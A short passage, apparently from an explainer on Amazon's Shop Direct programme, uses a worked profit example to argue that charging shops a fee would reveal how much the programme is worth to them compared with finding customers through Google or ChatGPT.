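| What happens if Amazon charges for Shop Direct | Many shops leave | Nearly all stay and pay |

A charge would be the most informative of these, because it would show how much the programme is worth to shops. Suppose a shop earns $3,000 a year in profit from customers who find it through Amazon, and could replace $2,500 of that through Google and ChatGPT. It would pay up to $500 to stay. If it could replace only $500, it would pay up to $2,500. Amazon would learn which case is more common from how many shops accepted each price.
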